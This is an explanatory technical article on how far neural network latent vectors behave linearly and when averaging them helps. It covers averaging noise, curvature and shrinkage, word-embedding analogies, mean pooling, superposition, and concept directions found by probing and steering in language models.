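# Approximate linearity in neural network representations, and when averaging them helps

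## What "approximately linear" means and what averaging does to a vector

Each layer of a neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the input's latent vector, embedding or representation. The part of the network that computes the vector is the encoder. Whatever uses the vector next is the reader. This can be the later layers, a decoder that turns the vector back into an image or a sound, a classifier, or a search for similar vectors. All the vectors that a layer can produce make up its latent space.

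Encoders and readers are nonlinear functions, but many experiments suggest that latent vectors combine roughly by addition. Engineers use this when they replace several latent vectors with their average, sometimes in networks that were never given an average during training. This often works. Researchers use "linear" for several different properties, so what we can conclude about a network from this success depends on which property we mean.

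### Three senses of linearity

An encoder whose latent vectors have only two numbers might turn a picture of a cat with a neutral expression into (1, 0), a smiling child into (1, 1) and a smiling cat into (2, 1). In this latent space, "cat" is the direction (1, 0), "smiling" is the direction (1, 1), and the smiling cat is their sum. A reader that subtracts the second number from the first detects cats, because it gives 1 for both cats and 0 for the child. A reader that uses only the second number detects smiles.

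The network in this example stores concepts as directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes the general form as f(x) = Az(x), where f(x) is the latent vector of input x, the columns of the matrix A are the directions, and z(x) lists how strongly each concept is present, with only a few entries above zero. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's informal research notes, Chris Olah conceded that an earlier definition from the same team had conflated two ideas. The first is that every concept occupies a single direction. The second is that concepts are linear in the mathematical sense, so the vectors of concepts present together add up and a stronger concept gives a longer vector. Olah considers the second property deeper, since most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional concepts but would have to start again if addition failed.

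An additive encoder gives a combination of two inputs the sum of their separate vectors, so testing for additivity requires a rule for combining inputs. The obvious rule for sound is to add the waveforms, which is what happens when two recordings play together. Torres, Moussallam and Meseguer-Brocal (2025) used this rule in *Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization*. They encoded a piece of music, then encoded its vocals, bass, drums and remaining instruments separately and added the four vectors. The error is the distance between this sum and the full piece's vector, divided by the length of the full piece's vector. An existing music autoencoder (a network that compresses a sound and restores it), which they retrained on their own data, had an error of 2.73. An encoder that gave every sound the same vector would have an error of 3, because the sum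 would be four times the full piece's vector. Pictures have no comparable rule, because adding the pixels of two photographs produces a double exposure, which people usually don't mean by a picture of two things.

A linear reader gives the average of several vectors the average of their separate readings. If g is the reader and v₁ to vₙ are the vectors,

g((v₁ + … + vₙ)/n) = (g(v₁) + … + g(vₙ))/n.

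The cat detector above has this property. The average of the vectors for the expressionless cat and the smiling child is (1, 0.5), and the detector outputs 0.5 for it, halfway between 1 and 0. Adding a cut-off, so that the detector outputs 1 above 0.75 and 0 otherwise, removes the property, because the average vector now gets 0 while the average of the two readings is still 0.5. A reader that adds a constant to its output passes the test for averages but fails the corresponding test for sums, because adding n readings counts the constant n times. The test for averages is easier to pass in this respect. The encoder that gives every sound the same vector does very badly on sums but would make no error on averages.

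These properties can occur separately. The detector with the cut-off reads vectors nonlinearly, even though they consist entirely of clean concept directions. Conversely, an encoder might arrange the months of the year in a circle, and a linear reader placed after it would still handle averages exactly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats the storage of features as directions and the next layer's access to them as separate assumptions. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. Fitting a linear classifier to latent vectors can show that a concept is available there, but not that later layers use it.

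The linear representation hypothesis is usually understood as the idea that networks store concepts as directions. It has no agreed formulation, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) remarks. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Victor Veitch counted at least three things that go by the name: a constant offset across pairs such as king and queen, the success of a linear classifier, and a vector that changes one attribute of the output when added. Veitch saw no obvious reason for these to occur together, but gave conditions under which they do. Lee and colleagues point out that the proof covers only a model's last layer, whereas most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Yao, Li and Liu conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

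Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim of linearity to a single model, layer, feature and dataset, and stating how much error the claim allows. That tolerance gives "approximately" an exact meaning. They argue that the common version of the claim, that some features are linear, is nearly irrefutable because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

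### Millidge's proposal

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed in a blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, that networks are almost completely linear inside. Millidge called the idea speculative and offered fifteen pieces of circumstantial evidence. Some concern latent vectors, such as the directions for sunglasses and long hair in image generators. Five concern adding or averaging a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so bear on linearity in the weights instead. As one commenter observed, a·sin(x) + b·cos(y) is linear in a and b but nonlinear in x and y. Similarly, a network could respond linearly to changes in its weights but very nonlinearly to changes in its latent vectors.

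Another commenter thought the proposal was wrong and easy to test by checking whether an image classifier f gives f(kx) close to k·f(x), and f(x + y) close to f(x) + f(y). Millidge replied that the map from input to output is clearly not linear and that he had never meant it to be. A footnote to his post had already said that a fully linear network would amount to a compute-heavy linear regression. In his simplified picture, a nonlinear encoder f maps an input x to a vector z, and a nonlinear decoder g maps z to an output y. The space of vectors z is the linear part, so sums, weighted sums and rescalings of these vectors should decode to outputs that show the corresponding sums and scalings of meaningful features. Elsewhere in the discussion, he guessed that networks are about 90% linear in their feature representations, but called the number completely uncalibrated.

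The reply resolves the objection but makes the claim less precise. A strictly linear image decoder would turn the average of a cat vector and a dog vector into a double exposure. In Millidge's version, the decoder should produce a picture that blends features of both animals. Whether a given picture does so is a judgment about meaning, so someone has to specify the right output before anyone can measure an error.

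Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, built a network that fits the encoder-decoder picture exactly by placing a matrix between two invertible networks. It is perfectly linear if "adding" two inputs means encoding them, adding the results and decoding the sum. They also proved that such a network can fit any finite set of training examples as closely as one likes. It is therefore a weak claim that coordinates exist in which a network is linear. Millidge's claim is stronger because it concerns networks that developed their latent spaces under ordinary training, with nothing in the design to enforce linearity.

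Many networks consist of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear in patches, so it may look linear over short distances and behave quite differently over long ones, which matters directly for averaging. A commenter in the thread guessed that networks are mostly linear on ordinary inputs but not on unusual ones.

### Noise, curvature and shrinkage

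Suppose that n latent vectors are all attempts at the same true vector. Each has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. (For a vector, the calculation applies to each of its numbers in turn.) The variance of the average error is the sum of all n² variances and covariances, divided by n². Of these terms, n are variances equal to s² and n(n − 1) are covariances equal to rs², which gives

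(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²)/n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

With s² = 1, r = 0.5 and n = 4, the result is 0.625, compared with 0.25 if the four errors were independent. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) gives the same derivation and adds that r can stand for the average correlation when the correlation varies between pairs.

Averaging more vectors never reduces the error below rs², the part they share. Four crops of one photograph of a dog in the snow all contain snow, so if snow shifts the encoder's output towards "wolf", the average shifts that way too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) expresses this limit as an effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.5, four vectors are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a million to just under 2. The gains also shrink quickly. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026) gives the reduction in variance from going from n to n + 1 vectors as s²(1 − r)/(n(n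 + 1)). With r = 0.5 and s² = 1, this is 0.25 for the second vector, 0.083 for the third and 0.042 for the fourth. All of this assumes vectors of equal quality. If one vector has an error variance of 1 and another has an independent error of variance 9, their plain average has an error variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the better vector alone.

A more accurate vector helps only if the reader can handle it. Let m be the average of the vectors and let g give a single number, such as the score for one class. Near m, a Taylor expansion approximates the reading of each vector as

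g(vᵢ) ≈ g(m) + ∇g·(vᵢ − m) + ½(vᵢ − m)ᵀH(vᵢ − m),

where ∇g is the slope of the reader at m and H is the matrix of its second derivatives there, which describes how it curves. In the average over all the vectors the slope term vanishes, because the deviations from m add up to zero. The curved term leaves ½tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, a record of how far and in which directions they spread around m, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The curvature error is therefore

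g(m) − average of g(vᵢ) ≈ −½tr(HΣ).

A reader that squares a single number has H = 2. For the inputs 1 and 3, the average is 2 and its reading is 4, while the separate readings, 1 and 9, average 5. The error is −1, as the formula predicts with Σ = 1. For the inputs 1.9 and 2.1, which are ten times closer together, the error is −0.01, a hundred times smaller, although the reader's curvature is the same. Statisticians call this error the Jensen gap (usually with the opposite sign), and *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) bounds it in terms of the spread of the inputs. The error can also be small when the vectors are far apart, if they spread only in directions along which the reader has no curvature, or if upward and downward curvature cancel.

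ReLU networks need care because their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. The error from averaging depends instead on whether the vectors lie in the same linear patch. For example, a single ReLU leaves 1, 3 and their average, 2, unchanged, so averaging causes no error. But it maps −1 and 1 to 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, while it maps the average of the inputs, 0, to 0.

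Averaging also shortens vectors. Take n vectors of length 1 whose average cosine similarity over all pairs is c (cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones). The squared length of their average is the sum of all n² dot products divided by n². Each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the other n(n − 1) average c, so the length is

√((1 + (n − 1)c)/n).

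The average of four vectors has length 0.96 if c = 0.9 and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. The expression under the root is the noise formula with c in place of r, so the same table works for both.

| r or c | Number averaged | Share of error variance left | Length of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
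| 0.9 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The shortening is easy to overlook. *Word Embeddings* (2020) averaged the vectors of the same word from two separately trained models, after rotating one latent space to match the other. The paper had assumed that the average of two unit vectors would still have length 1, but its experiments showed that it was generally shorter. Cosine similarities between words computed from the averaged vectors varied less than in the original models and were systematically too high.

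Whether the loss of length matters depends on how the vector is used. Cosine similarity ignores length, and many network layers begin by rescaling their input. For a decoder that uses length to measure intensity, shortening the vector weakens everything the vector represents, but this is easy to fix by restoring the original length.

A small loss of length does not prove that the averaged vectors have similar content. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, note that two random latent vectors from the same transformer layer often have a cosine above 0.5. This happens because all vectors from that layer share a large component. With c = 0.5, averaging any number of unrelated vectors preserves at least 71% of their length, and most of what remains is the shared component.

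### Averaging copies and averaging different contents

The noise formula assumes that the vectors all approximate one true vector. This is reasonable for several crops of one photograph or several recordings of one voice. The differences between these vectors are mostly noise, so their average is a better estimate of what they have in common than any single vector is. The vectors also tend to lie close together, which keeps both the curvature error and the shrinkage small.

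The differences between the vectors of successive words in a sentence, however, carry its content. Averaging these vectors, which is called mean pooling, compresses a hundred vectors into one of the same size. If each word contributes its own direction, the average contains every direction at a hundredth of its original strength. A system that uses the average can still distinguish the directions if they are nearly perpendicular and it can detect such weak signals.

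Hara, Kurita and colleagues measured part of the loss in *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026). An average keeps the centre of a cloud of word vectors and discards its shape, so two texts with very different clouds can end up with almost the same vector. Their score for this collapse is (1 − a)·b, where a is the distance between the two centres and b is the distance between the two shapes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed it for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 texts from Wikipedia. BERT, a general-purpose language model from 2018, had an average score of 0.396. GTE, which was derived from BERT and trained further to produce text embeddings, had an average of 0.018. Most of the eight adapted models they tested scored lower than their original models, but a version of the small model MiniLM rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

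Hara and colleagues attribute the improvement to the word vectors within each text, which lie closer together in the adapted models. Mean pooling loses little in these models because the encoder has already moved information about the whole text into every word vector, which makes pooling closer to averaging copies of the same content. The low scores therefore hold for these encoders after this training, but not necessarily for an arbitrary latent space.

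### Levels of training

The most favourable case for averaging is a network whose encoder and reader were both trained on averages. Torres and colleagues trained their music autoencoder this way by giving the decoder the average of two recordings' latent vectors and requiring it to restore an artificial mix of the recordings. They also multiplied latent vectors by random factors and trained the decoder to produce correspondingly louder or quieter sound. The encoder's additivity error fell from 2.73 to 0.60. When they decoded the sum of the four instrument vectors, the spectrum was 0.99 away from that of the decoded vector for the full piece. The distance was 5.21 for the autoencoder retrained without this treatment, which was trained on the same mixes but never on an averaged vector.

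When they tested each half of the method separately, training with averages reduced the distance to 4.24, and training with rescaled vectors reduced it to 1.68. Much of the ordinary decoder's difficulty with sums seems to come from their unusual length, which averaging largely avoids.

In other systems, the encoder stays fixed and only the reader is trained on averages. Success then shows that the averages still contain the information the task needs, but it shows little about linearity, because a nonlinear reader can learn whatever decoding the averages require. Untrained averaging, where neither the encoder nor the reader was trained on averages, is the most informative case, because any ability to handle them must have come from training for something else.

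### What a gain from averaging proves

Even when untrained averaging helps, this does not establish that the network is linear throughout its latent space. The earlier reader that squares its input is an example. If the true value is 2, the correct reading is 4. If four independent attempts at the true value each have an error variance of 0.01, the expected squared error is about 0.16 when the reader is given a single attempt and about 0.04 when it is given the average of all four. A parabola is curved everywhere, but averaging removes three quarters of the error here because the attempts lie close together, where the curve is nearly straight. Averaging fails for inputs as far apart as −2 and 2, because the reader returns 4 for each of them but 0 for their average.

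Averaging outputs can also reduce error for reasons unrelated to a network's internals. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) shows that, for squared error and any set of models, the average error of the predictions minus the error of their average exactly equals the variance of the predictions. If the true value is 9 and two models predict 8 and 12, their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The average prediction, 10, has a squared error of 1, and the difference of 4 is the variance of 8 and 12. When latent vectors lie close together, computing an output from their average gives nearly the same result as averaging their separate outputs, so averaging the vectors keeps most of this gain.

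Higher similarity scores are even weaker evidence, because averaging can raise them without any content being involved. Mitra and Kumar's formula gives an expected cosine of 0.02 for two random vectors of 4,096 numbers that share a modest common component, with the strengths they used in a simulation. The expected cosine rises to 0.71 for two averages of a hundred such vectors, because averaging cancels most of the random parts and keeps the common one.

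A direct test of the reader would take latent vectors from unrelated inputs, as far apart as any that normally occur in the network, and compare the reader's output for their average with the average of its outputs for each. The commenter who challenged Millidge suggested a scale that also suits this test, the typical distance between the outputs for two independent inputs. If the difference is small on that scale, the reader is close to linear over the whole region it uses. A better score from averaging near-copies doesn't establish this, because it is equally compatible with a reader that is smooth over short distances but strongly curved over long ones.

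## Adding and averaging word vectors

The best-known evidence that latent vectors can be added meaningfully comes from word embeddings, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. Tomáš Mikolov and three colleagues at Google introduced word2vec, a fast way of computing these vectors, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). They noted that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen". Earlier work had found this pattern in a recurrent network, a language model that reads text one word at a time, and the Google team designed word2vec to preserve it.

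Linear structure in word2vec is therefore not very surprising. A follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), acknowledges this but notes that the arithmetic also worked much better on vectors from highly nonlinear recurrent networks as their training data grew.

### From word counts to vector differences

The skip-gram version of word2vec goes through a text and predicts the neighbours of each word. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour, and the score of a pair is the dot product of the two. Training raises the score of pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for n randomly drawn neighbours per real one. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out in 2014 what these scores approximate. In the notation of *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024),

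eᵢ·oⱼ ≈ log(pᵢⱼ/(pᵢpⱼ)) − log n,

where eᵢ is the vector of word i, oⱼ is the neighbour vector of word j, pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair, and pᵢ and pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words. The first logarithm, called pointwise mutual information, is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started directly from the counts. They counted how often each word occurs within ten words of every other word, giving closer neighbours more weight. They then fitted vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each word, matches the logarithm of their count. Subtracting the equation for "steam" from the equation for "ice" gives, for any context word x,

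(w_ice − w_steam)·w̃ₓ = log(P(x | ice)/P(x | steam)),

apart from a constant that is the same for every x. In a corpus of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times less likely. The ratios for "water" and "fashion" were close to 1, so their logarithms are close to zero. The difference between the two vectors therefore records what distinguishes ice from steam and cancels what they share.

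GloVe also provides a small example of averaging copies. It learns two vectors for each word, which differ only because training starts from random values. Pennington and colleagues use the sum of the two, which typically performs slightly better than one alone.

The logarithm also explains the analogies. Suppose that royal words appear near "dress" twice as often as comparable ordinary words, and female words five times as often as male ones. If "man" has a frequency of 1 there, "king" has 2, "woman" has 5 and "queen" has 10. With raw frequencies, king − man + woman is 2 − 1 + 5 = 6, which doesn't match the 10 for "queen". With logarithms it does match, since log 2 − log 1 + log 5 = log 10. If the same pattern holds for every context word, the analogy holds for the vectors too.

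*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies co-occurrence frequencies independently of the others. The table of log-ratios then needs at most one more dimension than there are attributes, and every analogy holds exactly. Vectors fitted to the raw ratios satisfy the analogies only under narrow conditions, and stop satisfying them as the number of dimensions grows. Log-ratios also gave more accurate analogies than raw ratios on Wikipedia text. The model also explains an earlier finding that the king–queen analogy still holds after researchers delete the co-occurrences of all such male–female pairs, because the evidence for the analogy is spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

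### What the analogy test measures

A test question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?". The scorer computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The Google team released the original set of 19,544 questions with word2vec, and only an exact match counts as correct. GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words gave the correct answer to 75% of them.

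Scoring for an analogy of the form "a is to b as c is to ?" normally excludes a, b and c from the candidate answers. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) reports that when these words are allowed, the nearest word is c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%, so king − man + woman usually gives "king".

Let all word vectors have length 1, let p = b − a be the offset of the example pair, and let q = d − c be the offset from c to the correct answer d. The point c + p is more similar to d than to c only if p·q > |q|²/2. If the offsets have equal length, their cosine must exceed 0.5. Two offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would be far more aligned than chance would predict in 300 dimensions, but the arithmetic would still return c. Excluding the input words rules out c, so this weaker regularity can still count as a success. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also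 concludes that the offsets are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

It also allows some correct answers that don't depend on any regularity. Linzen ignored a and b, chose the nearest neighbour of c, and got 70% of the plurals right. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still got 45% right. Across all categories, however, accuracy was 60% with the offset and 24% with the nearest neighbour alone, so the offset does contribute.

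The choice of relations matters even more. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, pointed out that country-capital questions make up 57% of the semantic half of the original test. Their Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) covers 40 relations, ten each from inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and knowledge about the world. A GloVe model they trained scored 80.4% on the original set and 28.5% on BATS. A second model, built from log-ratios, scored 77% on capitals but 0% on animals and their shelters (such as fox and den).

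In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) found that accuracy on BATS falls as the answer gets farther from the input words. GloVe correctly answered 59% of the questions on inflection but only 8% of those on word formation, such as getting from "happy" to "happiness". The scoring rule causes some of the failures. If the question is "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the correct answer is "white", which the rule excludes because it is one of the input words.

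The gap between the two tests illustrates why Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity stated for a particular model, dataset and feature. A constant offset is a property of certain relations, not of the whole latent space. But the vectors may still contain the information when an analogy fails. Rogers and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trained method recovered relations that the offset had missed. ACL's *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a page that collects results on BATS, reports that methods using a whole set of example pairs do considerably better than methods using a single pair.

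### Why an average still identifies its words

Averaging the word vectors of a text requires different words to point in sufficiently different directions, but it doesn't require any analogy to hold. *Why is it Okay to Average Embeddings?* (Coleman, 2020) argues that unrelated collections of vectors are very unlikely to have similar averages if the vectors behave like random directions in many dimensions, even though infinitely many collections have the same average. With 128 dimensions, the chance that two such averages lie within 72 degrees of each other is at most about 0.2%.

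The same reasoning shows when we can recover individual words. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical size of 1/√d. Now take the average of k such vectors and compute its dot product with one of them. That vector contributes 1/k. The others contribute random amounts that partly cancel and have a typical total of about 1/√(kd). A word that did not go into the average gets only this noise, so a member stands out by a factor of

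(1/k)/(1/√(kd)) = √(d/k).

With d = 1,024 dimensions and k = 16 averaged words, a word in the average scores about 0.0625, which is 8 times the typical noise of about 0.0078. Random noise exceeds five times its typical size less than once in a million tries, so all 16 words should score higher than the absent words, even in a vocabulary of 400,000. With 256 averaged words, a word in the average scores only twice the typical noise. About 9,000 of the 400,000 absent words would then score higher than a typical word in the average, so the scores would no longer identify the averaged words individually.

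This calculation reads the average with a dot product, so it has no curvature error, and the shrinkage of the average affects words in the average and words outside it equally. Averaging word vectors therefore works without any assumption about how a deep network handles averages. CBOW, a version of word2vec, learns to predict a word from the sum of its neighbours' vectors.

The argument weakens when vectors are correlated, as real ones are. In the example with 16 words, an absent synonym with a cosine of 0.8 to one member scores about 0.05, close to the member's 0.0625. An absent word can even score higher than a member that is unrelated to the other words. For example, "hospital" scores 0.075 if it has a cosine of 0.3 with each of four members, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". Coleman acknowledges that the words of a text depend on its topic and are not independent draws. This correlation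 makes the topic easier to identify, because related words reinforce the direction they share, but it makes the exact words harder to recover.

### How many directions fit

A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* reproves a standard result that m random directions in d dimensions can have all their pairwise cosines below μ as long as m is less than about e^(dμ²/4). For d = 1,024 and μ = 0.2, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the number of dimensions squares that figure, to nearly 800 million. Using nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

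Superposition works only if few features are active at once, since each active feature interferes with reading the others. The paper calculates how many dimensions are needed to store m features, at most k of them active, and recover the strength of every feature within a fixed error. For a linear decoder, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and any arrangement of the features needs at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k). A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). It can use a method from compressed sensing that finds the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed vector. For 16 active features out of a million, ignoring constant factors, k² log m gives about 3,500 dimensions for the linear decoder, and k log(m/k) gives about 180 for the nonlinear one.

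For the guarantee to hold for every possible combination of features, the number of dimensions has to grow in proportion to k², because all k active features might disturb a reading in the same direction. The error is then about kμ, so μ has to shrink in proportion to 1/k, and halving μ takes four times as many dimensions. In the earlier calculation for averages, the disturbances mostly cancelled, so the number of dimensions had to grow only in proportion to k. Adding a constant and an activation function such as a ReLU to the linear reader does not reduce the number of dimensions needed for the guarantee by much.

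The direction used to read one feature needs to be nearly perpendicular to the directions that store the others, but the stored directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. In the two-number example at the start, "cat" and "smiling" were only 45 degrees apart, but smiling didn't affect the cat detector. A trained reader can compensate for correlated vectors in this way, but a plain similarity search can't, because it reads each word with the same vector that stores it.

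### How additive current embeddings are

*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore", with the sum of the vectors for their two halves, embedded separately. The average cosine similarity was 0.85 for embedding models from Google and Mistral and 0.61 for one from OpenAI. BERT, an older model, had the highest score, 0.89, but was the least additive of the four, because its vectors for unrelated compounds were almost as similar to each other. Cosine similarity ignores length, so averaging the two halves' vectors would have given the same scores as adding them.

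A linear formula with fitted weights raised the cosine to 0.92 for Google, 0.91 for Mistral and 0.77 for OpenAI, and did better than a small neural network given the same task. Much of what the plain sum misses is therefore still linear. The results were as good for invented compounds such as "zoodough" as for real ones. Nagar and colleagues infer from this that additivity comes from the models' architecture and not from their training. But the test included only trained models, so it cannot separate the effects of architecture and training.

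In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) included an untrained model. They used 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, labelled with concepts such as "location" and "genre", and averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination of concepts. They then fitted one vector per concept using 89 of the 90 combinations, and predicted the embedding of the remaining combination by adding the vectors of its concepts. As a baseline, they repeated this with shuffled labels.

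| Model | Cosine of prediction | Cosine with shuffled labels | Correct combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT (sentence embeddings) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% |
| OpenAI, small embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 44% |
| BERT, 20,000 training steps | 0.88 | 0.77 | 55% |
| BERT, 2 million training steps | 0.95 | 0.91 | 48% |

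Llama scores 0.94, but shuffled labels already give 0.82 because its vectors share a large common component and are far from perpendicular. Guo and colleagues conclude from the cosines of untrained BERT that additivity emerges during training. The last column complicates this, since the untrained network already found the right combination in 44% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. Sentences about the same concepts tend to share words, and even a random network preserves some information about its input words. Training clearly improves the result further.

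The same method worked less well on word2vec. Guo and colleagues predicted the vectors of words such as "weightily" from their roots and suffixes. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was low, at 0.44, though higher than for every shuffled version.

Additivity also depends on whether the network has already processed the parts together. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compared summed vectors of word fragments with the vectors of whole words. In every model tested, the match was better when the model had processed the fragments together first. Each fragment's vector could already contain information about the other, as in the text encoders of Hara and colleagues. This result is therefore weaker evidence that separately computed vectors add up.

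## Concepts as directions inside language models

Word2vec and GloVe give "bank" the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each token (a word or part of one) at every layer, and the vector depends on the preceding text. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the vectors accumulate information about the whole passage, such as its language or tone. The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea behind king − man + woman to these vectors and to more abstract properties.

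### Versions of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The usual wording, that networks represent features as directions, does not specify how many features this covers. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a strong form, in which all or nearly all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some or many are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative, because finding many directions does not show that a network contains nothing else.

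One of Smith's arguments against the strong form is that a network can follow a rule without storing it. A network that plays chess probably has vectors for the positions of the pieces. But it might move knights correctly through many small computations, with no vector for the rule itself. A complete list of the network's directions would then leave out part of what it does.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch asked what it means for a single concept to be linear. They formalized the three properties that Veitch listed in the talk mentioned earlier, calling them subspace (the constant offset), measurement (the linear classifier) and intervention (the added vector). Under their definitions, offsets such as queen − king and woman − man must point the same way but can differ in length, and the added vector must leave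 unrelated concepts unchanged.

### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. To find one for French as opposed to English, a researcher runs many passages in each language through the model and records each passage's latent vector at one layer. The direction is the average of the French vectors minus the average of the English vectors.

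To see why this works, suppose that the vector of passage i is

hᵢ = b + zᵢv + uᵢ,

where b is a component common to all vectors from that layer, zᵢ is 1 for French and 0 for English, v is the direction we want, and uᵢ is everything else about the passage, such as its topic and style. The difference of the two averages is

v + (average u of the French passages − average u of the English passages).

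The common component b, which made unrelated vectors look similar in several earlier tests, cancels exactly, while the other content cancels gradually as the number of passages grows. If both collections cover the same mix of topics and the uᵢ vary independently with a typical length of s, then n passages per language leave a remainder of typical length s√(2/n). Suppose v has length 1 and s is 10. With one passage per language, the remainder has length 14 and hides v. With 100 passages, it has length 1.4, and the result has a cosine of about 0.58 with v. With 10,000 passages, the cosine is 0.99.

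The method therefore averages vectors with different contents. In mean pooling, this is a disadvantage because it weakens the content of each word. Here it is the purpose, because averaging reduces what varies within a class while keeping what its members share. No later layer takes the averages as input, so the procedure causes no curvature error.

Averaging doesn't remove consistent differences between the classes. If the French passages are more often about men than the others, the result includes some of the direction for "male", however many passages we use. Matched pairs reduce this problem. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" share almost everything except the concept, so most of the unrelated content cancels within each pair. Park and colleagues used matched pairs of words. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum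 Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out, this restricts their method to two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express.

A difference of means exists for any two sets of vectors, so computing one doesn't show that the concept has a direction. Showing this requires a test on new examples.

### Probing and steering

Park and colleagues tested the output vectors of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The model has one fixed output vector γ(y) for every token y. It predicts the next token by comparing these with λ(x), the last layer's latent vector for the text x:

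P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each pair of words, they computed the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and measured how far the difference between the pair's own vectors pointed along it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. This test is easier than the analogy questions, because the differences only have to align better than chance, not lead to the exact word.

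Probing tests the measurement property. A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes latent vectors as its input. Researchers usually train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones, but the softmax formula provides one without training. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities gives

log(P(queen | x)/P(king | x)) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)),

so a direction computed from output words should also work on texts. Park and colleagues applied the French–Spanish direction to passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, and it separated the two languages. The male–female direction did not.

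Steering tests the intervention property by adding a vector while the model is running. Without steering, the most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". When Park and colleagues added 0.1 times their male–female vector, the most likely word became "Queen", and from 0.2 it was "queen". At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. In a related test, the vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

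The best vector for steering generally differs from the one used for probing. In the two-number example from the beginning, "cat" had the direction (1, 0), but the cat detector subtracted the second number from the first, which is a dot product with (1, −1). Adding (1, 0) to a latent vector raises the cat score by 1 and does not change the smile score. Adding (1, −1) raises the cat score by 2 but also lowers the smile score by 1. Park and colleagues therefore converted each probing direction into a steering vector by multiplying it by the inverse of the output vectors' covariance matrix.

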